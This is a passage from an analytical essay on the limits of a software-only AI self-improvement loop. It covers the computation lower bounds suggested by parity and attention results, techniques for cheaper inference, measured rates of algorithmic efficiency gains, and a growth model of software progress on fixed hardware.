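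Reed's point about unrecorded knowledge applies even to an AI that learns efficiently. By the data processing inequality, an AI can't work out a factory's unwritten tricks from text that contains no trace of them. However, a software-only loop doesn't have to make chips. For AI research, a company has its own code, past experimental results and years of messages between researchers, and it can get more experience by putting AI researchers to work. If 100,000 copies worked for a month, they would accumulate more than 8,000 years of experience. But they learn from it only when they find out whether their ideas worked, and testing many of those ideas takes a training run on the same fixed chips. Much of the shortage of data in AI research is therefore a shortage of computation for experiments.

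Outside AI research, the shortage would be harder to overcome. A loop might produce systems that are very good at improving software but still need months of real cases to become good at law or medicine. Developers can shorten the wait by paying more experts, but they can't make a clinical trial finish in a week. How much this matters depends on how well a learning method developed on digital tasks carries over to other work, which Patel and Davidson disagree about. Developers could test this by training a model on a wide range of digital skills, leaving out one profession, then counting how many examples from human experts it needs to learn that profession.

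## The least computation that training and answering need

Theorists use a simple puzzle to study how much computation it can take to extract information that the data already contain.

### Three hidden bits out of fifty

Each example in the puzzle is a row of 50 random bits with a label. The label depends on the bits at three positions, which are the same in every example. It is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, a rule called parity. The learner has to work out the three positions from the examples.

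There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50 (50 × 49 × 48 / 6). Identifying one of them takes 14.3 bits, and each label supplies at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 15 examples. Twenty are usually enough. A wrong choice predicts each label correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong choices that are left, and after 20 examples there is about a 2% chance that any remain.

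But a guess with two of the three positions right still predicts only half the labels correctly, the same as a guess with none right, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. This is bad for gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, because each adjustment depends on averages over a batch of examples, and here those averages contain almost no signal.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain how much computation this takes. A learner that sees only approximate averages over examples, such as how often the label is 1 when bit 7 is 1, needs on the order of n<sup>k</sup> such averages to find k hidden positions among n. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify them. For 3 positions among 50, n<sup>k</sup> is 125,000. (These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show only the scale.) The same bound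 applies to gradient descent unless it measures its gradients very precisely.

Barak and colleagues then trained many small networks on puzzles with up to 30 bits and 4 hidden positions. With suitable settings, the networks solved every puzzle within 100,000 steps. For most of a run, a typical network did no better than guessing, and then its error suddenly dropped to zero. It had been making progress all along, because the gradient is slightly different for the hidden positions. In one version they analysed, the difference is about 1/n<sup>(k−1)/2</sup>, or 1/50 here. Detecting a signal this faint takes about 50², or 2,500, examples, more than a hundred times as many as are needed to determine the answer.

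A computer can check all 19,600 choices in this small puzzle almost instantly. With 10 hidden positions among 1,000 bits, there are 2.6e23 choices, and the minimum number of examples is 78. Checking every choice at one operation each would take about as much computation as a brain uses in its first ten years.

### A better algorithm, until the labels are noisy

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, solves this puzzle with much less computation than checking. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position is hidden and 0 if not. Each example then becomes an equation, because its label shows whether the unknowns at the positions where the example has a 1 add up to an odd or an even number. Finding 50 unknowns takes 50 independent equations, which slightly more than 50 examples will usually provide. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with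 Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the number of steps as about n³ for n positions, however many are hidden. For the 1,000-bit puzzle that is 1e9 operations instead of 2.6e23.

Noticing that the puzzle is a set of equations saves 14 orders of magnitude of computation, more than Forethought's central estimate of the room left for improvement in all AI software. But the method needs about 1,000 examples, when 78 could be enough. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, know of no fast method that needs far fewer than n examples when k is about log n, as it is here.

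Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. Each label still supplies 0.53 bits, so the minimum number of examples for the large puzzle rises only from 78 to 147. But Gaussian elimination fails if even one equation is wrong. A set of 50 random equations is free of errors about once in 200 tries, so for 50 bits the learner can keep trying new sets. For 1,000 bits, which need 1,000 equations, the chance is about 2 in 1e46. With this much noise, the best methods for finding a few hidden positions improve only moderately on checking every possible choice.

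Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the belief that noisy parity is hard to solve. But nobody has proved that it is, and Chen and colleagues found a faster method for when the noise is low. The method picks a random subset of positions, assumes it contains all the hidden ones, and solves the smaller puzzle. If that fails, it tries another subset. So the least computation needed is unknown even for this well-studied problem.

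*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, describes many similar gaps, where the data are sufficient in principle but no known fast algorithm can make full use of them. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) analyses a training method for one such problem, in which the label depends on a hidden combination of k inputs out of d. The method needs about k<sup>s</sup> examples, where s measures how well the signal is hidden. That matches the limit for learners that work from averages, but about k log(d/k) examples could be enough in principle. If k is 100, d is a million and s is 3, the method needs about a million examples, while about 900 could be enough.

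Most real learning is easier than parity because partial knowledge helps. Someone who knows half of French grammar gets more sentences right than someone who knows none. Barak and colleagues leave open how much of language or programming contains parity-like problems, where several facts are useless until the learner has all of them.

Worked examples also make parity much easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one of three hidden bits leaves only two to find, which for 50-bit puzzles cuts the examples needed from about 2,500 to about 50. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a small language model learned 100-bit puzzles from examples with the intermediate steps written out. When the steps always came in the same order, the number of examples it needed hardly depended on how many bits were hidden.

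This supports Davidson and Houlden's claim that better data can save a great deal of computation, and for hard enough puzzles the saving would far exceed their factor of 300. But, as with any teacher, the computation used to find the steps has to be counted too.

### Five ways to answer more cheaply

Running a trained model also takes some minimum amount of computation, which limits how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computation for inference among the possible bottlenecks. As a starting point, suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and uses all of them for every token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 1e12 FLOP.

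Developers can store the parameters less precisely. In the most extreme models in practical use, each parameter can only be −1, 0 or 1. It then holds log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58, bits, about a tenth as many as a 16-bit parameter, and multiplying by it means adding, subtracting or skipping. Microsoft released such a model with about 2 billion parameters in April 2025, and it did about as well on standard tests as ordinary models of its size. The number of operations stays the same, but each takes less energy, and the chip has less data to fetch. By Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as computing with it.

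How far precision can be reduced depends on how much knowledge the model stores. A parameter can't take up less than one bit, so a 16-bit parameter can shrink at most 16 times, and a network that stores 2 bits of knowledge in each parameter can shrink at most 8 times before it loses some of that knowledge. Training gains less than inference because a single update is too small to move a parameter from 0 to 1, so developers usually keep a precise copy of each parameter while they train. Fixed hardware also limits the gain, because the newest AI chips do 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic but have no faster mode for 1.58 bits.

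Sparse activation means using only part of the network for each token. In the usual design, called mixture of experts, a small router sends each token to a few of the many blocks in a layer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them per token. The real saving is less than this roughly 23-fold reduction, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token could match it with fewer than 117 billion. The lower limit is the share of the network needed for a given token, and nobody knows how small that is.

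Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored about 80%, the version with 14 billion parameters about 70%, and the one with 1.5 billion about 29%. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the 14-billion version reduces computation per token by a factor of less than three. The knowledge a model must hold again limits how small it can be. The network of 500 million parameters that could just hold an expert's 1e9 bits would use 1e9 FLOP per token, a thousandth of what the starting model uses. A model that looks facts up when it needs them could be smaller still, though it would have to process whatever it looked up.

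In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, a pass yields on average 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4, tokens. A longer draft raises the average, but never above 5. This saves time but not computation, because the large model processes five tokens to keep 3.4. It saves time because a chip that generates one token at a time spends most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. A company that runs thousands of copies can keep its chips busy by processing many conversations together, which leaves little idle time to recover.

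Routing sends easy tasks to a small model and saves the large one for hard tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. If 70% of the work goes to a model that uses a twentieth of the computation, the average computation per task falls by a factor of three. Even if the small model used no computation, the factor could not exceed 3.3, because the other 30% of the work still goes to the large one. Research probably has a larger share of hard tasks than ordinary office work, and the router has to estimate a task's difficulty before the task is solved.

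### Why the savings do not multiply

The table applies all five to the starting model, using invented but reasonable factors.

| Saving | Factor on its own | Factor when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Precision from 16 bits to 1.58 | 10 | 4 |
| A tenth of the parameters used per token | 10 | 10 |
| Distillation to a fifth of the size | 5 | 2 |
| Speculative decoding | 3.4 | 1 |
| Routing 70% of the work to a model 20 times cheaper | 3 | 1 |
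| Product | about 5,000 | 80 |

The saving from lower precision falls to 4 times because of the chips. The saving from distillation falls to 2 times because distillation and sparse activation both remove parameters that a given token doesn't need. Together they cut the main model's computation by a factor of 20, so routing to a model that needed 20 times less computation than the original saves nothing more. Speculative decoding adds no saving because the table measures computation and assumes the chips are busy.

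Lower precision and distillation also use up the same spare capacity. At 16 bits per parameter, the starting model takes up 8 trillion bits of memory, and at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it can hold 1 trillion bits of knowledge. Cutting the precision by a factor of 10 and the size by a factor of 5 would leave 160 billion bits of memory, enough for at most a sixth of that knowledge. Factors of 4 and 2 would leave exactly 1 trillion bits, the least that could hold all of it.

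Developers have already taken much of the factor of 80. OpenAI's open model stores most of its parameters in about 4 bits and switches off most of the network, so the gain left from these five techniques for a company at the frontier is probably closer to a factor of 10 than 100. Other gains could come from shorter hidden reasoning or from designs that nobody has thought of yet.

### What the bounds on attention assume

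In a transformer, attention compares each token with every other token, so a text of n tokens needs about n² comparisons. In a standard design that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, the comparisons take as much computation as all the other work once the text reaches about 25,000 tokens. At a million tokens, they take about 40 times as much. A method that avoided most of the comparisons would therefore save a great deal of computation on very long texts but little on short ones.

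Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, worked out when such a method can exist. Each token has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Attention multiplies a query by every key, raises e to the power of each result, and uses the answers as weights in an average. If the numbers in the lists are small enough, a simple polynomial approximates the exponential well. An algorithm can then summarise all the keys once instead of comparing every pair, and its running time is almost proportional to n. Once the numbers exceed about √(log n), one key can outweigh all the others, and finding it seems to require looking at every pair.

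The second half of the result depends on an unproved assumption, the strong exponential time hypothesis. It concerns satisfiability problems, in which a program must set yes-or-no variables to meet a list of conditions. The hypothesis is that when each condition may involve many variables, no method is much faster than trying every combination. Alman and Song showed that fast, accurate attention could be used to find near neighbours in a large collection of points, and Rubinstein had already shown that a fast way of finding them would disprove the hypothesis.

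Their bound only ruled out fast algorithms that give extremely accurate answers, and language models tolerate a good deal of error. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, covered rough answers too. When the values to be averaged lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. Under the same hypothesis, they proved that no much faster algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every input, even if it may first process the stored text at length. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, extended the quadratic bound from one attention operation to a whole transformer, showing that computing all of its attention operations together is essentially no faster than computing them one at a time.

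These bounds are for the worst possible input. *Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions* (2025) studied matrices derived from attention in trained language models and found that the n largest entries add up to about as much as all the others combined. Under that assumption, it gives an algorithm that takes far fewer than n² steps. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the numbers in real models are rarely as small as Alman and Song's fast method requires, and propose a method that doesn't need them to be so small. The bounds also concern how the amount of computation grows with length, so they allow a method that always does n²/100 comparisons.

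They also don't apply to models that replace attention with something else, such as Mamba, which reads a text in time nearly proportional to its length. To limit every architecture, one has to bound a task. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) does this for the task of finding the two most similar documents in a collection. If the hypothesis holds, no program can do this in much less than quadratic time for large collections, so a model that always runs faster must fail on some of them.

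This limit matters little in practice. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs. If each comparison takes 100 operations, an ordinary program can compare them all in about 50 million operations, a tiny fraction of what a large language model uses for one token. A model that reads quickly could run such a program when needed.

### Search that no researcher can shorten

Hard search problems limit every researcher in the same way, because intelligence can't remove work that every method requires. Suppose that trying all combinations is the best method for some problem, and a company has enough computing power to do this for 60 yes-or-no variables. If its software becomes a trillion times more efficient, it can handle about 100, since each extra variable doubles the work. A million AI researchers working in parallel add only 20 variables.

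Research may not run into such problems often. Programs regularly solve satisfiability problems from engineering with huge numbers of variables, because those problems have structure to exploit. A better researcher can also change the question, looking for a better training method instead of the best possible one. A better method is all anyone needs, and most improvements to AI training help at least a little by themselves.

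The difficulty returns when changes help only in combination. Suppose a company has 100 candidate changes to its training method, and three of them work only together. Testing all 161,700 sets of three at 1e20 FLOP each takes 1.6e25 FLOP, which is easy for a company that can do a training run of 1e28 FLOP. If five changes must be combined, there are 75 million sets, and testing them takes 7.5e27 FLOP, three quarters as much as the run itself. A theory that explains why the changes interact could shorten the search, as Gaussian elimination did for parity. Without one, a thousand times more AI researchers would not reduce the number of tests.

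### What follows for the ceiling

The bounds on attention and parity can't confirm or refute a figure such as 12 orders of magnitude. They describe only how the required computation grows with the size of a problem, and expert ability isn't a problem of known size.

The knowledge argument gives a rough minimum for inference in networks that store their knowledge and use all of it for each token. That minimum is about a thousandth of the starting model's 1e12 FLOP per token, or about a tenth of what remains after the 80-fold saving in the table. Sparse activation and looking facts up could reduce the computation per token further. But a small model may need to reason for many more tokens to solve the same problem, which would raise the computation per finished answer again.

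The parity results are a reason to doubt that an expert could be trained on the least data that contains enough information, with correspondingly little computation. How much more training would need depends on whether the obstacle is gradient descent or the task. If it is gradient descent, a different kind of algorithm might save many orders of magnitude of computation, as Gaussian elimination does for parity with clean labels. If learning about the world is more like learning parity with noisy labels, there may be no method that does much better than the ones we have. Most of the evidence on learning comes from networks trained with gradient descent, so it can't show which is the case.

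## What measured efficiency gains show about the room left

Nobody can yet derive the least computation that training needs, but several groups have measured how fast the amount developers use is falling. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that published estimates range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year for the same capability. A fast fall doesn't show that much room is left. In sorting, the switch from checking every pair to merge sort cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 55 and left about 5% to gain. Judging how much room is left in AI requires knowing where the savings came from and whether developers could have made them without ever-larger training runs.

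### Two ways to measure the rate

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less computation. A line through those models gives the yearly rate. Hernandez and Brown used this method in 2020 and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. Software seems to have contributed little if early methods could reach the level with slightly more computation, and nearly everything if the level is so hard that they might have needed an enormous amount.

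*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) applied the method to language models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of twelve scores on the index. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 57-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, and the median gave 16-fold. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

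The slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest was for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation, on Epoch AI's estimates. The slope was so steep because Grok 3 used computation inefficiently, not because software improved that much in a week. The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates, because it draws the line through the models that used the least compute, and a model can appear to be one of them because someone underestimated its compute. An early version of the analysis, which included a couple of such mistakes, gave 200-fold. Scher reran it without Grok 3 and another model that a critic considered wasteful, and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. The critic thought the method unreliable but still forecast about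 a 13-fold fall over the next year.

Some of the compute saved in training is now used at inference. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that came out seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it reasons at length before it answers. Each token costs about the same, so the extra tokens make it more expensive to run.

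The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected data on how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. They took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective by a constant percentage every year, and found the percentages that best matched the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly threefold each year.

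A study that Epoch AI published in late 2025 used a simpler formula, which Scher describes. A model's capability score equals k times the logarithm of its training compute, plus a number that stands for the quality of its software. The estimated software gain depends heavily on k, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. As an invented example, suppose the best score rises 15 points in a year while training compute grows fourfold. If k is 10, the extra compute explains 6 of the 15 points, and the remaining 9 correspond to an eightfold gain from software. If k is 15, the software gain is only 2.5-fold, and if k is 7, it is 35-fold. The study got its values of k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. It estimated a sixfold software gain each year, with a range of 2 to 50 across the Llama families.

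This approach also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, calls that clearly false in Epoch AI's 2026 overview of the evidence. If laboratories with poor software make up for it with larger runs, the formula understates the value of compute and overstates the contribution of software. If the laboratories with the best software also have the largest runs, the error goes the other way. The economist Parker Whitfill, who raised the problem, argued that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated.

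| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | Fitted formula | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
| Scher, models from 2023 to 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI's study of late 2025 | Fitted formula | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 overview | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

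Ho gives his range an 80% chance of containing the truth and says his guess might change from day to day. He tries to include post-training, the training after the main run. The other estimates capture little of it because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. One attempt to measure post-training estimated a gain of about tenfold from the first reasoning models on science and maths tests.

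I would trust an efficiency gain of "several times a year", but not much beyond that. Ho believes even this because different methods and a few direct comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Scher calls his figure a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. It measures progress towards the downward ceiling. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know what is possible and can learn from the leader's model. It is harder to measure how much the best laboratory's software would improve on a constant budget, because nobody trained a huge model with the methods of 2012 for comparison.

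### Transformers against older networks

To find out which inventions produced the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Their oldest design was the LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

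Most of the improvements since 2017, such as better ways of scaling the numbers inside the network, each made training less than twice as efficient. The gains also shrank when combined. In the smallest runs, all the changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Davidson and Houlden estimated the room for improvement beyond the brain by multiplying seven guesses, and this result is experimental evidence that such products come out too high.

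The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Each tenfold increase in computation removed about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable error and 19% of the transformer's. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16. Extending the trend lines to 1e23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000 times, close to the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had calculated for 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised the measured gains to 7.9 and 29 times. They now extend the lines only to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of large runs in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360 times.

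Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a correction to how developers scale up training contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. A 2020 OpenAI study had advised developers to spend extra computation mostly on larger networks, but the Chinchilla rule of 2022 showed that they should add text at the same pace. The measured gain from this correction grows with scale without any further discovery. By the formula in the revised paper, it is 3.7 times at 1.3e22 FLOP and more than 100 times at 1e26.

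Their curves also show that the downward and upward distances can differ in practice. By the fitted curves, a transformer would match an LSTM trained with 1e22 FLOP using roughly 300 times less compute, a downward gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need roughly 3,000 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1e22 FLOP, an upward gain of 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The estimate for 2023 is open to doubt because it lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 1e17 FLOP. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured result at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. A different way of varying it gave anything from 17 to 2.16 million. Epoch AI adds that the effect of scale might itself change with scale. The mistaken advice of 2020 also came partly from experiments that were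 too small. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers while hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

I still think the main finding is probably right in direction. The steeper slope appears within the measured range, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variation tested. But the experiments can't establish how large the effect is at the scale of a modern training run.

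### What a fixed stock of chips would have missed

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much AI software efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 without larger training runs. In its first set of figures, software actually became 21,400 times more efficient over that period, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain would have come from the transformer itself.

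The revised figures lead to much the same conclusion. A developer who already had the transformer in 2017 and could train with 1.3e22 FLOP throughout would have gained a factor of 3.7 from the better mix of text and parameters and a factor of 2.6 from everything else. Together that is about tenfold in six years, or less than 1.5-fold a year, not counting better data and post-training. This is far below the tenfold a year that Ho guesses for the present.

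A rate measured against an old method may also fail to measure progress beyond the current one. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. They assume it halves the compute a transformer needs at any scale. As developers train larger models, the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A software-only loop would start from the newest methods, so only gains over those would help it.

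That example may understate the advantage of mixture of experts. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with scale, reaching 7 times at 1e22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 1e20 FLOP in the other. If so, even more of past progress depended on larger runs.

For a loop on fixed hardware, then, old discoveries would stop becoming more valuable, but new ones could still be valuable at once. The transformer's gain was modest in 2017 partly because training runs were small. A comparable discovery by a company that can already use 1e28 FLOP in training would give its full gain on the first large run. According to Forethought's note, each level of compute may also open up its own pool of possible improvements. A loop that begins at an unexplored scale might therefore find more improvements than the past would suggest, so scale-dependence could count for or against a software intelligence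 explosion.

Finding such methods would take a lot of computing power. The 2020 advice and the Chinchilla rule do about equally well at around 1e20 FLOP, so tests at that size would not have shown which was better for a large model. Many ideas have the opposite problem, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Testing candidates at full scale would use a large share of the loop's fixed stock of chips.

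### The case that better data did most of the work

The experiments with LSTMs used the same collection of web text for every model, so they could not measure gains from better text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks these gains were the larger part of what is called algorithmic progress. He considers it misleading to subtract the growth in compute from total progress and call the rest "algorithmic". Developers used to train on web pages with little change. They now filter and rewrite the text, and generate much of it with AI systems, to suit the tasks they want models to do. Millidge does see real algorithmic advances in the past few years, including the methods that made reinforcement learning work, but he regards even the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough. Trial and error teaches a model nothing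 until it succeeds some of the time, and better earlier training got models to that point.

The clearest test so far is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text collection, then trained models on the combinations. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model. No run used more than 1e19 FLOP. Models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by how well they predict any one collection, so Patel and Han scored them on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

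Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57-fold a year), well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two. These results conflict less with the LSTM experiments than they may seem to, because Patel and Han start in 2019, after the transformer had arrived, and both studies find that later changes to the model saved little compute at small scale.

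Patel and Han's overall rate is half the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found. They suggest that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale. They also point out that much research on model design aimed to keep large runs from breaking down, not to save computation. Training a very large network can fail because the adjustments to its parameters suddenly explode or shrink to nothing. Several well-known inventions prevent this, which makes more compute usable but helps little in an experiment at 1e19 FLOP.

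The data gains might also shrink at larger scale. Low-quality training text does a lot of harm to a small network because the network can store little. A large network can store more, and may do better with more text of lower quality than with repeated passes over a small, clean collection. Forethought cites work claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. But Epoch AI observes that models improved considerably over 2025 although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

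Gains from data are the more encouraging kind for a loop on fixed chips because they don't need larger training runs. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of this progress came from trying different text and seeing how the model did, which automated researchers could do too. But nearly all the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, so better filtering can help only until the best pages are all included. After that, the loop would have to create new text, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text could sustain the gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the process without stopping it.

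### Compute borrowed from a larger model

Distillation makes software look more efficient than it is, because the usual estimates count only the small model's training. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller model of similar ability with 3e24. Comparing the two training runs suggests a 33-fold gain, but the company has used 1.03e26 FLOP in total, slightly more than for the large model alone. If the large model also wrote ten trillion tokens of training text at 1e12 FLOP each, that took another 1e25 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the small model.

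A loop would benefit from distillation, since smaller models leave room for more copies. But Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without letting the same compute budget reach a higher one.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the measured progress distillation explains, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. In its late 2025 study, Epoch AI left out models known to be distilled, and got similar results when it included them. Scher includes them because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. That makes sense for predicting when a capability will take little computation to reach, but it is a poor way to estimate the limit of software improvement, because that estimate has to count the teacher model's computation.

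Distillation is also a reason to doubt some of the agreement between estimates. The threefold figure from Ho and colleagues is close to two others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of prices found that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about threefold a year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these similar numbers describe quite different things. The first two concern training, while the price study concerns inference, where the post attributes most of the improvement to distillation.

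### How the gains compare with the estimated ceiling

No one has documented a gain in training efficiency close to the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for. The largest gain Gundlach and colleagues measured directly was 29-fold, and Patel and Han measured about 15-fold. None of Scher's lines falls by as much as three orders of magnitude between its first model and its last, even though they include distillation. The 22,000-fold gain is 4.3 orders of magnitude, but Ho and colleagues reached it by compounding a yearly rate over nine years, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

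These gains are only weak evidence against a distant ceiling, since human researchers made them in only about a decade. There is also no sign of the slowdown one might expect near a limit. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after various dates and found it was, if anything, slightly faster afterwards, though their method would have missed a modest change and their data stop in 2023.

The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers give a rough idea of how much another advance as large as the transformer might add. At 1e28 FLOP, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be about 4 orders of magnitude measured downward and nearly 6 measured upward. A new design that improved on the transformer by as much would by itself roughly reach the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, which starts at 6. The calculation extends the curves eleven orders of magnitude past the largest LSTM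 run, so it shows only that reaching 6 doesn't require many such advances.

It does require something other than the steady yearly gains in the headline estimates. If the transformer was typical, most of the remaining improvement would come from a few discoveries whose gains appear at large scale, and no one knows whether another is left to find. If Millidge is right, more of it would come from data, and would depend partly on how much new material AI systems can produce and check on the chips they have.

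## How an approaching limit slows the loop

The number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling determines how far a software-only loop could go, and the loop's speed depends on how much more research each gain takes than the one before. Davidson and Houlden, who put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first automated researchers, combined both factors in a small model and simulated the loop.

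### The growth law

The model follows one quantity, the level of software S. S doubles whenever software improves by as much as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, whether it makes them cheaper, faster or more capable. It rises at the rate

dS/dt = a × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>, where R = L<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1−α</sup>

R is research effort, which combines the AI researchers' thinking (L) with the compute for experiments (C), and a is a constant. C never changes, because the stock of chips is fixed, and L grows in proportion to S. Dividing by S and collecting the exponents gives the growth rate:

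(dS/dt) / S = constant × S<sup>λα − β</sup>

In the central case, λ is 0.6 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. α is 0.5, which gives thinking and experiments equal weight, and β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, is 0.25. When software doubles, the extra thinking speeds research up by a factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or 1.23. But the next improvement is harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2<sup>0.25</sup>, or 1.19. Growth is then about 3.5% faster than before.

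Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. Each doubling of software then takes 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies software, and so the number of AI researchers, by 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.3, which is more than the doubling needed to keep the same pace. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, and p determines how sharply.

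In the model, a constant r above 1 means that software becomes infinitely good on a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 11 days and each later one takes 3.4% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 11 months. The model therefore needs a limit on how good software can get.

### Where the value of 1.2 comes from

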